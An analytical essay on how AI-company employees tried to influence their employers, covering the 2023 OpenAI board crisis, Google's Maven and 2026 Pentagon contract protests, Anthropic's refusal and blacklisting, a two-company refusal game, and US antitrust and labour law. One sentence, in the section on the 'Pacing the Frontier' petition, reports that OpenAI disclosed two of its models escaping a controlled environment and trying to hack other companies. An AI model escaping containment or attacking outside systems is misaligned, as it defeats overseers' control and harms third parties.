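The signers thought they were rescuing OpenAI from its directors, whom they called "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Nadella agreed, describing the affair in court as "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Even Shear, whom the board had appointed, said it had handled Altman's removal "very badly", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* reported. A law firm hired by the new board later found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that nothing he did "mandated" his removal, according to Fortune (2024). This finding doesn't show that the old board lacked good reason to remove him, since a board can have good reason to replace a chief executive without being obliged to.

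Toner and McCauley say that Altman resisted oversight and that they could not trust his word. On their account, the staff defeated the board that was meant to restrain him. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that choosing and judging the chief executive is among a non-profit board's most important tasks, and that it is appropriate to dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI on Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose, but it did not rule on whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

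Later events give the critics some support. Nadella testified that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" as directors because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones, and OpenAI closed both of its long-term safety teams in 2024. It might have done so under the old board too, though that seems less likely.

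The two accounts are compatible, because the directors could have been right about Altman and still have acted so clumsily that they lost the staff's confidence. But the staff had no good way to judge whether the directors were right. Most employees had never seen the memo or heard from the people whose complaints were in it. With very little information, they used their enormous leverage to support the leader they knew.

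### If the staff had opposed Altman

If the staff had wanted Altman out, the board had backed him, and no other employer had been ready to hire them all, California law would still have let them leave. But almost everything else that helped them would have worked against them.

If the staff had instead protested against Altman, individual researchers could still have found good jobs, but they would have scattered among several companies, while OpenAI kept the models and the computers. Their protest would have endangered the share sale instead of rescuing it. Under exit agreements that became public in 2024, those who quit and criticised the company could have lost equity they had already earned. Altman would also have seen who had signed, so the first signers would have taken the greatest risk, and cautious colleagues would have had good reason to wait.

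Sutskever's conduct suggests that a staff campaign against Altman would have had poor prospects. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but believed it was not feasible until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He then took his case to three directors in secret rather than to 770 colleagues. Sutskever was among the most admired scientists in the field and sat on the board. An ordinary engineer who objects to a contract has neither advantage, and usually has to persuade the executives who signed it.

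## Why did Google's staff win in 2018 and lose in 2026?

In 2018, Google's employees asked their executives to give up military AI work, and the executives agreed to let a Pentagon contract run out. In April 2026, more than 600 employees asked them not to sign a far broader contract, and within about a day news broke that the executives had signed it.

### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out objects in drone footage, which helps the military find targets. Google supplied some of the AI. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work in 2018 and at least 12 resigned over it.

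In 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", which keeps a computer system cut off from outside networks. Google needed one to win contracts involving sensitive military data. Silbermann, writing as a law student at Harvard, traces the larger protests of that year to this refusal. Bloomberg reported at the time that Google postponed the feature, but the nine delayed it by a few years at most. By May 2025, according to EconoTimes, Google was selling an air-gapped system authorised for classified Pentagon work, and customers could run its Gemini models at the top-secret level.

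In June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. Days later Google published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That autumn it also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Turner attributes that decision to the principles, although Google also said it lacked some of the required government certifications.

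Maven continued after Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Google's part. The Next Web puts the investment in Palantir's version at $13 billion. Employees who didn't want their own work used to find targets got what they asked for, but their refusal did very little to keep AI out of targeting altogether.

### Between the protests

For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed Laura Nolan, an engineer with the same surname who resigned over Maven. Laura Nolan said Google reacted to the protest by shutting many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Managers had good reason to worry about how fast staff could organise, because about 20,000 employees worldwide had walked out together later in 2018 over sexual harassment and other grievances.

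In November 2019 Google fired four engineers who had spoken out against its business decisions. Google said that they had broken its data-security rules.

The next large dispute was over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to supply cloud services to Israel's government. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract forbids either company to shut down the services or deny them to particular government bodies. Google therefore couldn't withdraw midway in response to employees' objections without breaking the contract. In April 2024 protesters sat in at Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 employees almost at once and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all, saying they had disrupted colleagues' work. Like the 2019 dismissals,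 these firings removed some of the people most willing to act first.

In February 2025 Google deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. He later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner objects that the new test, whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, is not a principle, because managers can apply it case by case. Staff who opposed a weapons contract could previously point to a published promise, but after the change they had to argue that their managers had weighed the benefits and harms wrongly.

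By 2026 Google also had a defence business to protect. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme in December 2022, and in March 2026 it began supplying the Pentagon's workforce of three million with AI agents for unclassified work.

### The April letter and the contract

Turner writes that in January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the military and defence contractors to stop using its products. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed agreements.

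Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) made public on 27 April the Google letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down all classified work. The Next Web reported that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it. A third of all signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

The letter mainly argued that Google would not know what the Pentagon did with its AI. Classified networks are air-gapped, so Google cannot see what users ask a model or what they do with the answers. Harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", and better contract terms would not help if Google could not check whether the Pentagon followed them. The signers concluded that Google had to refuse every classified use.

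This is a strong argument against relying on contractual promises. But it also made the demand harder for Google to accept, since the company would have had to give up all classified work, including harmless work. Turner thought the letter set the limit in the wrong place, but he signed because he considered it better than no limit.

He says the first reports of a signed deal appeared on the same day as the letter. He learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., because Google never announced it internally. The executives may have decided before Pichai saw the letter.

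The terms were close to what the signers had feared. Besides giving up any veto, Google agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request, according to Turner. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Experts told Nolan that the contract's wording on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons creates no enforceable duty. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on some kinds of surveillance, though only part of that contract is public.

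A week later the letter had around 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who talked to Nolan anonymously. The researcher said many colleagues still hadn't heard of the deal. In a memo to staff, Google had said that it "proudly" works with the US military but had not mentioned the new contract.

### Turner's campaign to win over one executive

While lobbying against the deal, Turner thought that Google would hardly care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to ten people, or even one, who would be hard to replace. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

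He had a tactical reason for relying on one person. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Once a few had accepted, the others would doubt that anyone else was serious and would stay too. A threat from Dean alone could not be broken up this way, although he could still say no.

Turner gathered about 250 signatures from colleagues on a petition asking Dean to act, and several senior employees indicated they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. At Turner's request, Dean also signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

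The brief seems to have had some effect. Turner quotes a March *New York Times* report that said Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract over staff protests in 2018, and that the brief added to their concerns. The officials' doubts may have slowed the negotiations but did not end them.

Turner drafted a 25-page alternative framework that set limits on autonomous targeting and on using AI to profile people. A seven-member body chosen by the chief scientist would review government contracts. Executives could overrule its decisions, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose when they did. Hassabis referred the framework to two senior policy staff. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that junior staff gave it a first review and their seniors never replied. Other senior managers kept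 assuring him that Google would not sign such a deal.

Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the contract by threatening to leave. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never made the threat. That inference is shaky, since Google might have heard the threat and decided to risk losing him. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean left in August 2026, the same week that Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post. Turner knows of no public evidence that Dean left because of the Pentagon contract.

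### Resignations and the lifetime gag

Turner resigned in June. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Collins (2026) reported Mayrhofer's departure that month in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*.

Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Kirsch, a research scientist, told the BBC that Google's oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for using AI safely in military and classified settings. Google responded that it reviews public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI principles. The BBC also reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but didn't say how many.

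Liguori had spent months trying to change Google from within. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels. She told Breese that those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". She formally resigned on 20 October.

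Her interviews broke her contract's lifetime ban on criticising Google. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the prospect of a lawsuit was different. After she spoke out, colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), and some protested.

In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google dropped the restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged, so existing staff have only the executive's word. Still, this was a real concession, made within about two weeks of Liguori's resignation. Google lost almost nothing by it compared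 with what it would lose by giving up a Pentagon contract.

### The union bid

DeepMind's UK staff began seeking union recognition in May. By the Communication Workers Union's count, 98% of its members at DeepMind backed the bid (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Employees outside the union had no vote. The members wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

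That last demand is probably the easiest for Google to grant, because it could move an objector to other work and find a replacement. The right would still protect people like the nine engineers of 2018, and more people might refuse if they knew they would keep their jobs.

Refusing work would do less against the 2026 contract than against Maven. Maven was a separate project with its own team, which could refuse to build a specific feature. The Pentagon now uses Gemini, a general-purpose model that a large part of DeepMind works on. Someone who makes Gemini better at reasoning also makes the Pentagon's copy better, even if they never join a military project.

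The union campaign's answer to this problem is "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. A strike would hurt Google much more than a petition, but it would also be far more demanding for the strikers, who would have to stop their ordinary work.

The unions applied for a recognition ballot in November and for now have no formal role at DeepMind.

### The two protests compared

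Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 in late 2025, so the share of employees who signed fell even more than the number of signers.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | A few million dollars, with hopes of much more | Not public |
| Signers | About 4,000 | More than 600, rising to about 1,000 |
| Share of Alphabet's staff | Nearly 5% | 0.3%, rising to 0.5% |
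| Resignations | At least 12 | Four named people by October, plus an unknown number of others |
| Rivals' conduct | Palantir took over the work | OpenAI, xAI and others accepted similar terms; Anthropic refused |
| Government pressure | No known threat to punish Google | A deadline for all AI contractors, and the blacklisting of Anthropic |
| Internal channels | Busy mailing lists and an internal social network | Many lists closed, and no internal announcement of the deal |
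| Labour market | Strong demand for most engineers | Layoffs for many, fierce competition for a few stars |

Opposition probably fell less than the number of signatures did. The 2018 petition circulated for weeks while staff argued about a contract they knew existed. In 2026 Google signed the deal before most employees had heard of the letter, and some never heard about the deal.

### Which differences mattered most?

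A dozen resignations could not have done much direct damage to a company of 85,000 people. In 2018, Google's executives were probably more worried about what might follow, such as further departures, trouble with recruiting and bad publicity. They also had little to lose by giving way. Emails that The Intercept obtained that year showed Google hoped Maven would eventually bring in $250 million a year, but even that was tiny beside the $110 billion in revenue it reported for 2017.

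Google's staff probably lost in 2026 mainly because refusing would have cost the company much more than in 2018. The Next Web values the market for classified AI at tens of billions of dollars. A company could also lose more than the contract it turned down, as the Pentagon had shown by pressing defence contractors to drop Anthropic's products. A judge later called the blacklisting illegal retaliation, but Google's executives could not have counted on a court to undo the harm quickly.

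Google could still turn down military work when less was at stake, which fits this explanation. In 2026 it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review.

The 2018 cloud bid is harder to explain by contract size, because Google withdrew from bidding on a contract worth up to $10 billion. It might well have lost the bid, so the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. The government also did not threaten to punish Google for withdrawing. If fear of punishment mattered more than the size of the contract, employees might do much better under an administration that let companies say no.

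There is some evidence against giving fear too much weight. In late February, before the Pentagon carried out its threat against Anthropic, Turner was already citing reports that Google was close to accepting the same terms for classified work. Google had removed its weapons pledge a year earlier. Its leaders may simply have wanted the business, in which case less government pressure would not have helped the staff much.

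Rivals' conduct only partly explains the different outcomes. In 2018, Google withdrew from Maven even though a rival was ready to take it over. In 2026, the companies accepting the Pentagon's terms were Google's main competitors in AI, and their agreements made it easier for Google's executives to defend Google's own.

Laura Nolan blames layoffs and cost-cutting for weakening employees' position. This could explain why fewer ordinary engineers took a risk, but star researchers had as much bargaining power as ever. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that two of them left DeepMind within days of each other in June. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had brought back in a deal worth more than $2 billion, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Neither is publicly known to have used the possibility of leaving to bargain over the Pentagon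 contract.

We can't tell from two cases how much each difference contributed, because nearly all of them changed in management's favour at once. Nor can we tell whether staff could have stopped the 2026 contract by threatening to do more than petition. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had always come from making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. In 2026 nobody is known to have threatened a mass resignation or a research strike before Google signed, and those who resigned did so afterwards, a few at a time.

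## Can staff at rival companies hold a common line?

When Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir took over the work and the Pentagon kept its AI. Staff who persuade only one company to refuse a government demand may likewise only shift the work to a competitor. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI therefore tried to get both companies to refuse the same demand.

### A game with two companies

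Suppose a government asks two AI companies to drop their limits on how it may use their models. The government's business is worth 4 to a company that gets all of it, or 2 to each if they share it. Leaders at each company place a value of 3 on keeping the limits, but the limits hold only if both companies refuse. If only one refuses, the government imposes a penalty of 2 on it.

| Outcome | Company A's payoff | Company A's payoff if staff make accepting cost 2 |
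|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 3 | 3 |
| A accepts, B refuses | 4 | 2 |
| Both accept | 2 | 0 |
| A refuses, B accepts | −2 | −2 |

Without staff pressure, A does better by accepting, whether or not B accepts. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B refuses, and 2 instead of −2 if B accepts. B is in the same position, so both accept and get 2, although each would get 3 if both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Telling A what B plans to do doesn't change this, because A does better by accepting either way.

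Now suppose that staff at each company would punish leaders who accept, for example by resigning, and that this lowers the company's payoff by 2. If B refuses, A now does better to refuse too, so a joint refusal is stable. But if B accepts, A still does better to accept. A should therefore refuse only if it thinks the chance that B will refuse is above two in three. At 50%, refusing is worth 0.5 on average and accepting is worth 1. At 90%, refusing is worth 2.5 and accepting 1.8.

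Leaders could also escape the dilemma without staff if each could see the other's answer and change their own before the government signed anything. A company that accepted would then gain little, because its rival would follow and both would end up with a payoff of 2. This is hard to arrange when contracts are secret, and it gets harder with more companies because the government needs only one good supplier.

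### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model available on the military's most sensitive systems. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage limits with permission for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or technically block a forbidden use.

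On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. He said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would treat it as a danger to the military by designating it a supply chain risk, or he might treat it as essential by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security.

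Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the label had previously applied only to foreign companies.

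Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By that estimate, the threatened punishment was at least ten times the value of the agreement.

Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, a judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had illegally punished it for its public criticism. The judge noted that the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei about a deal, saying "we are very close here". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk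 designation of Anthropic* (2026), that ruling supports keeping Claude out of the military's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

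Refusing alone has harmed Anthropic less than Hegseth threatened. A preliminary injunction suspended the measures at issue in the San Francisco case within a month, and other parts of the government kept working with the company on its newer model, Mythos. But if the Washington ruling stands, the next company to consider refusing will have more to fear.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Google and OpenAI employees began signing an open letter in the week of the ultimatum. It asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Its stated purpose was "to create shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece 2026). The organisers, who worked for neither company, checked that each signer was a current employee. About half of the signers made their names public.

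The letter gained signers quickly. Axios counted just over 200 on the evening of Thursday 26 February. The total had passed 450 when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared. By Saturday 666 people had signed, 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand.

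Saturday's signers were about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff and 1% of OpenAI's. Most people at Google don't build AI models, so the share among those who do was probably higher. The Decoder also reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff had written separately to Jeff Dean to ask for the same two limits.

In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026), seven unions and campaign groups representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft made their first joint statement. They asked executives at all three companies to reject the Pentagon's terms and to disclose their contracts with immigration and border agencies. The groups had good reason to involve cloud-computing staff, because all three companies host government data, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI.

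According to the letter, the Pentagon could divide the companies only while nobody knew where the others stood. In the game, this is true only if leaders already expect accepting to do them more harm than good. The letter asked for a refusal but did not threaten resignations or strikes, so it gave executives little reason to expect such harm. It also showed what some employees wanted, but Google's leaders needed to know what OpenAI's leaders would do.

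### OpenAI's agreement

In a memo to staff on Thursday evening, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits and called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry". But he also said in the memo that he was seeking a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified networks, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. OpenAI reached that deal on Friday night, within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting.

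People disagree about whether OpenAI broke the common line. Altman said the agreement respected both limits, partly because OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei called these protections "safety theater". The published wording allowed all lawful purposes and mostly tied the limits to existing law, so it did little to answer Anthropic's objection that existing law allows too much.

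Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned about a week later. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". By then the deal was signed, and Nolan's report mentions no other departure from OpenAI over it.

In early March Altman admitted OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He announced new wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys commercially. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a separate contract change. These changes were improvements, but they did not address weapons, and the word "intentional" is open to interpretation.

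Employees can't easily check what their own company has promised, let alone what a rival has. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. A government lawyer told The Intercept, Biddle's publication, that the document was the signed version, then hours later told it to disregard that answer.

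### What the staff campaign changed

The campaign's clearest effect may have been on OpenAI's surveillance terms, which Altman changed within days of signing, while his staff were criticising the deal. But customers were angry too, and Claude had just overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart, so it is hard to tell whether staff or customers worried him more. The letter may also have encouraged him to endorse Anthropic's limits in public, though he still took over work that had been Anthropic's.

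Employees also had a small part in Anthropic's court victory. On 9 March, more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits. The San Francisco judge cited it as evidence that the government's measures would discourage AI researchers from debating risks openly. The government hadn't contested that point, so the brief probably did not decide the case. OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief in the Washington case, and Anthropic lost there.

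The campaign did not prevent the designation or the spread of "any lawful use" terms. xAI had accepted them before the letter appeared, Google signed its own classified contract in April, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude on classified systems.

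The staff's best chance was probably in the last days of February. Officials didn't regard xAI's model as a full substitute for Claude, so if Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon would have had no good replacement ready. Even at Anthropic, the leaders decided to refuse, and there is no public evidence that employees forced them to.

### Antitrust law

The companies could commit to a common line by signing an agreement to refuse, but that would be risky under US antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to deal with a customer can count as an illegal boycott.

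The closest precedent is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal price-fixing, although their customer was a government and higher fees might have improved the defence their clients received. AI companies would have a better argument, because they would be refusing certain uses rather than demanding more money. But in a 1978 case about engineers' fees, the Court refused to accept public safety as an excuse for restricting competition. The federal officials who decide whether to sue would also work for the government the companies had refused.

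Each company may still decide on its own to refuse, even if partly because it expects its rivals to do the same. In the game, antitrust law therefore lets A act on its guess about B but makes it legally risky for the two to exchange promises.

Antitrust law gives employees much more freedom to coordinate than their employers. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not an article of commerce. Together with later law, it generally exempts workers from antitrust liability when they act jointly in their own interests and do not conspire with businesses. A letter signed by employees of two companies is lawful advocacy. A joint strike would probably be exempt too, but no court has ruled on a strike over how customers use AI. Employees could lose the exemption if executives used them to pass promises between companies.

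A refusal that avoids antitrust law can still break labour law. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a federal law restricting injunctions against strikes covered such a refusal, even though its motive was political. In another case that year, the Court ruled that the dockworkers' union had broken labour law because its boycott harmed companies that had no dispute with the union.

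### Asking the government to bind everyone

Antitrust law generally lets companies and their employees lobby together for a rule that applies to all of them. Such a rule would remove the dilemma, because no company could gain by accepting what its rivals refused. The July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* took this approach by asking the US government, rather than the signers' employers, for the means to slow AI development.

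The petition's signers included vice presidents at Meta and Google, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). It came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a controlled environment and tried to hack other companies. Executives had little to lose by supporting the petition, since it didn't call for any company to slow down alone.

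In June the government had used export controls against Anthropic, showing that it could hold back a model. But it had not agreed to slow the whole industry, and in the autumn the Treasury secretary ruled out a pause.

Appealing to the administration is even less promising when the administration is making the demand. Congress could still limit what counts as lawful use. In March, several of the worker groups behind the February statement asked Congress to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data without a warrant.

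## Does labour law protect private employees who protest over how their work is used?

Antitrust law leaves staff at rival companies free to sign a joint letter, but it doesn't stop their employers from firing them for it. In the United States, protection from being fired has to come from labour law, which covers employees who complain about pay or safety much better than those who object to who their employer sells to.

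Private employment in every US state except Montana is "at will". An employer may dismiss someone at any time, for a bad reason or none, unless a contract provides otherwise or a law forbids the reason. The constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, not private employers.

Many US states let people sue if their employer fires them for refusing to break the law. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed such a claim by a man who said he had lost his job for refusing to help fix petrol prices. An engineer fired for refusing to build something plainly illegal could rely on the same rule, but it wouldn't help her if she objected to a use that was dangerous yet lawful.

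Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives private employees the right to act together for collective bargaining "or other mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

An employee who thinks her employer has punished her for protected action can complain to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). The board's general counsel, whom the president appoints, decides whether to prosecute. If the general counsel declines, she generally can't take the same claim to court herself. If she wins, she usually gets her job back and her lost pay, minus whatever she earned elsewhere in the meantime. A researcher whom a rival hires within weeks may get almost no back pay, so the law does little to deter her employer from firing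 her.

### Who counts as an employee

The Act does not cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others on the employer's behalf. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managers who help set company policy. The Act covers most AI researchers because it expressly includes professionals, but it may not cover a research lead who assigns tasks and answers for the results.

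The directors and vice presidents who signed Google's April 2026 letter almost certainly had no protection under the Act. Jeff Dean would not have had any either if he had threatened to leave. Senior people often have the most leverage, but they have to use it without the Act's protection.

### Acting together

The action must also be "concerted". A petition with 20 signers clearly meets this requirement. The Board held in *Meyers Industries* (1986) that one person's complaint can also count if she is trying to start group action, but it has changed its position on how much evidence of that it requires.

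In *Alstate Maintenance* (2019), the National Labor Relations Board ruled against an airport porter who had objected to handling a football team's luggage because such teams tipped badly. He had said "we" and spoken in front of his colleagues, but the Board did not think this was enough to show that he was acting with them. In *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), it dropped the *Alstate* factors and went back to weighing all the circumstances. OnLabor's *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness but Leaves Mutual Aid or Protection* points out that the Board did not revisit which issues employees may act together on, which is the harder problem for people protesting over AI.

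### Interests as employees

Of the leading cases, *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) protects the widest range of employees' aims. Eastex had stopped staff from handing out a union newsletter that supported a higher minimum wage and opposed a "right-to-work" law, which would have weakened unions. Although the company controlled neither policy, the Supreme Court protected the newsletter because both issues affected "employees' interests as employees". The Court warned, however, that some political causes would be too remote from those interests.

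The Board and the courts have usually held that Section 7 does not protect employees who protest a product's effect on the public. *Profit, Mission, and Protest at Work* (Crain, 2024) gives examples. Nurses who complain purely for their patients' sake are not protected, and school-bus drivers who raise children's safety are protected only if they are also worried about their own safety, pay or benefits. In 2016 the Board ruled against a dance teacher who had criticised her employer's choreography as unsuited to the Hispanic community it served, although it called her conduct "admirable".

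An AI researcher who objects to what a customer does with a model is in much the same position as the dance teacher. The researcher would be safer discussing her salary with colleagues because, as Crain explains, the Board has protected conversations about pay even when nobody was yet planning to act together.

Even if employees at an AI developer unionised, their union would have little hope of forcing talks about a Pentagon contract. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning contractor had dropped a nursing home as a customer and dismissed the 35 people who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the contractor did not have to bargain with their union over dropping the customer, even though their jobs depended on it, because decisions about the scope and direction of a business belong to management. The ruling concerned bargaining, but the Board and the courts have also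 applied its reasoning to Section 7.

A union might not even be able to see the contract. Bouverat describes a 2021 memorandum from the general counsel's office about a hospital that shared patients' data with Google. The nurses' union had asked for the agreement, and the office advised that the hospital could refuse because the deal had nothing to do with the nurses' employment.

### Leaflets, strikes and refusing one task

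Employees with a protected aim can still lose protection because of how they protest. In the *Jefferson Standard* case (1953), television technicians whose union was negotiating with their station handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes as second-class but didn't mention the labour dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty because they had disparaged the company's product without connecting the criticism to their own working conditions. Researchers who publicly call their employer's model dangerous run a similar risk.

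Under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), an employer may not fire lawful strikers, but it may hire permanent replacements and keep them when the strike ends. Strikers who have been replaced then have to wait for vacancies. The threat of replacement is serious for most workers but much weaker for the few researchers whom an employer cannot quickly replace.

The law is harsher on a partial strike, in which employees stay at work but refuse some of their duties, and an employer may fire them for it. In *NLRB v. Montgomery Ward* (1946), a federal appeals court ruled against mail-order staff who refused to process orders from another of the company's sites, where workers were on strike. The court held that they could have stopped work altogether, but could not choose which tasks to do while drawing their wages.

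This rule is hardest on people who refuse a single project but want to carry on with the rest of their work, as nine Google engineers did in 2018 when they refused to build an air gap. To avoid the rule, they would have had to stop all their work, give up their pay and delay projects they had no objection to. Few people will do that over one feature, and those who do are still protected only if Section 7 covers their aim.

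### Twenty researchers and a surveillance model

Suppose 20 researchers at a private American developer refuse to tune a model that will pick out protesters in crowds for a government customer. The use is lawful, none of the researchers supervises anyone, they have no union, and they carry on with their other work. Although they are employees acting together, the company can fire all 20 because they are trying to protect the public rather than themselves and are refusing only part of their job.

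If the employees stop work completely and walk out, they avoid the partial-strike rule, but their aim is unchanged. Silbermann concludes that walkouts over the ethics of a company's business are "almost certainly" outside Section 7. The company could therefore probably fire them rather than just replace them. Their position would improve if they also had a real grievance about their own jobs, such as the punishment of a colleague who had declined the project.

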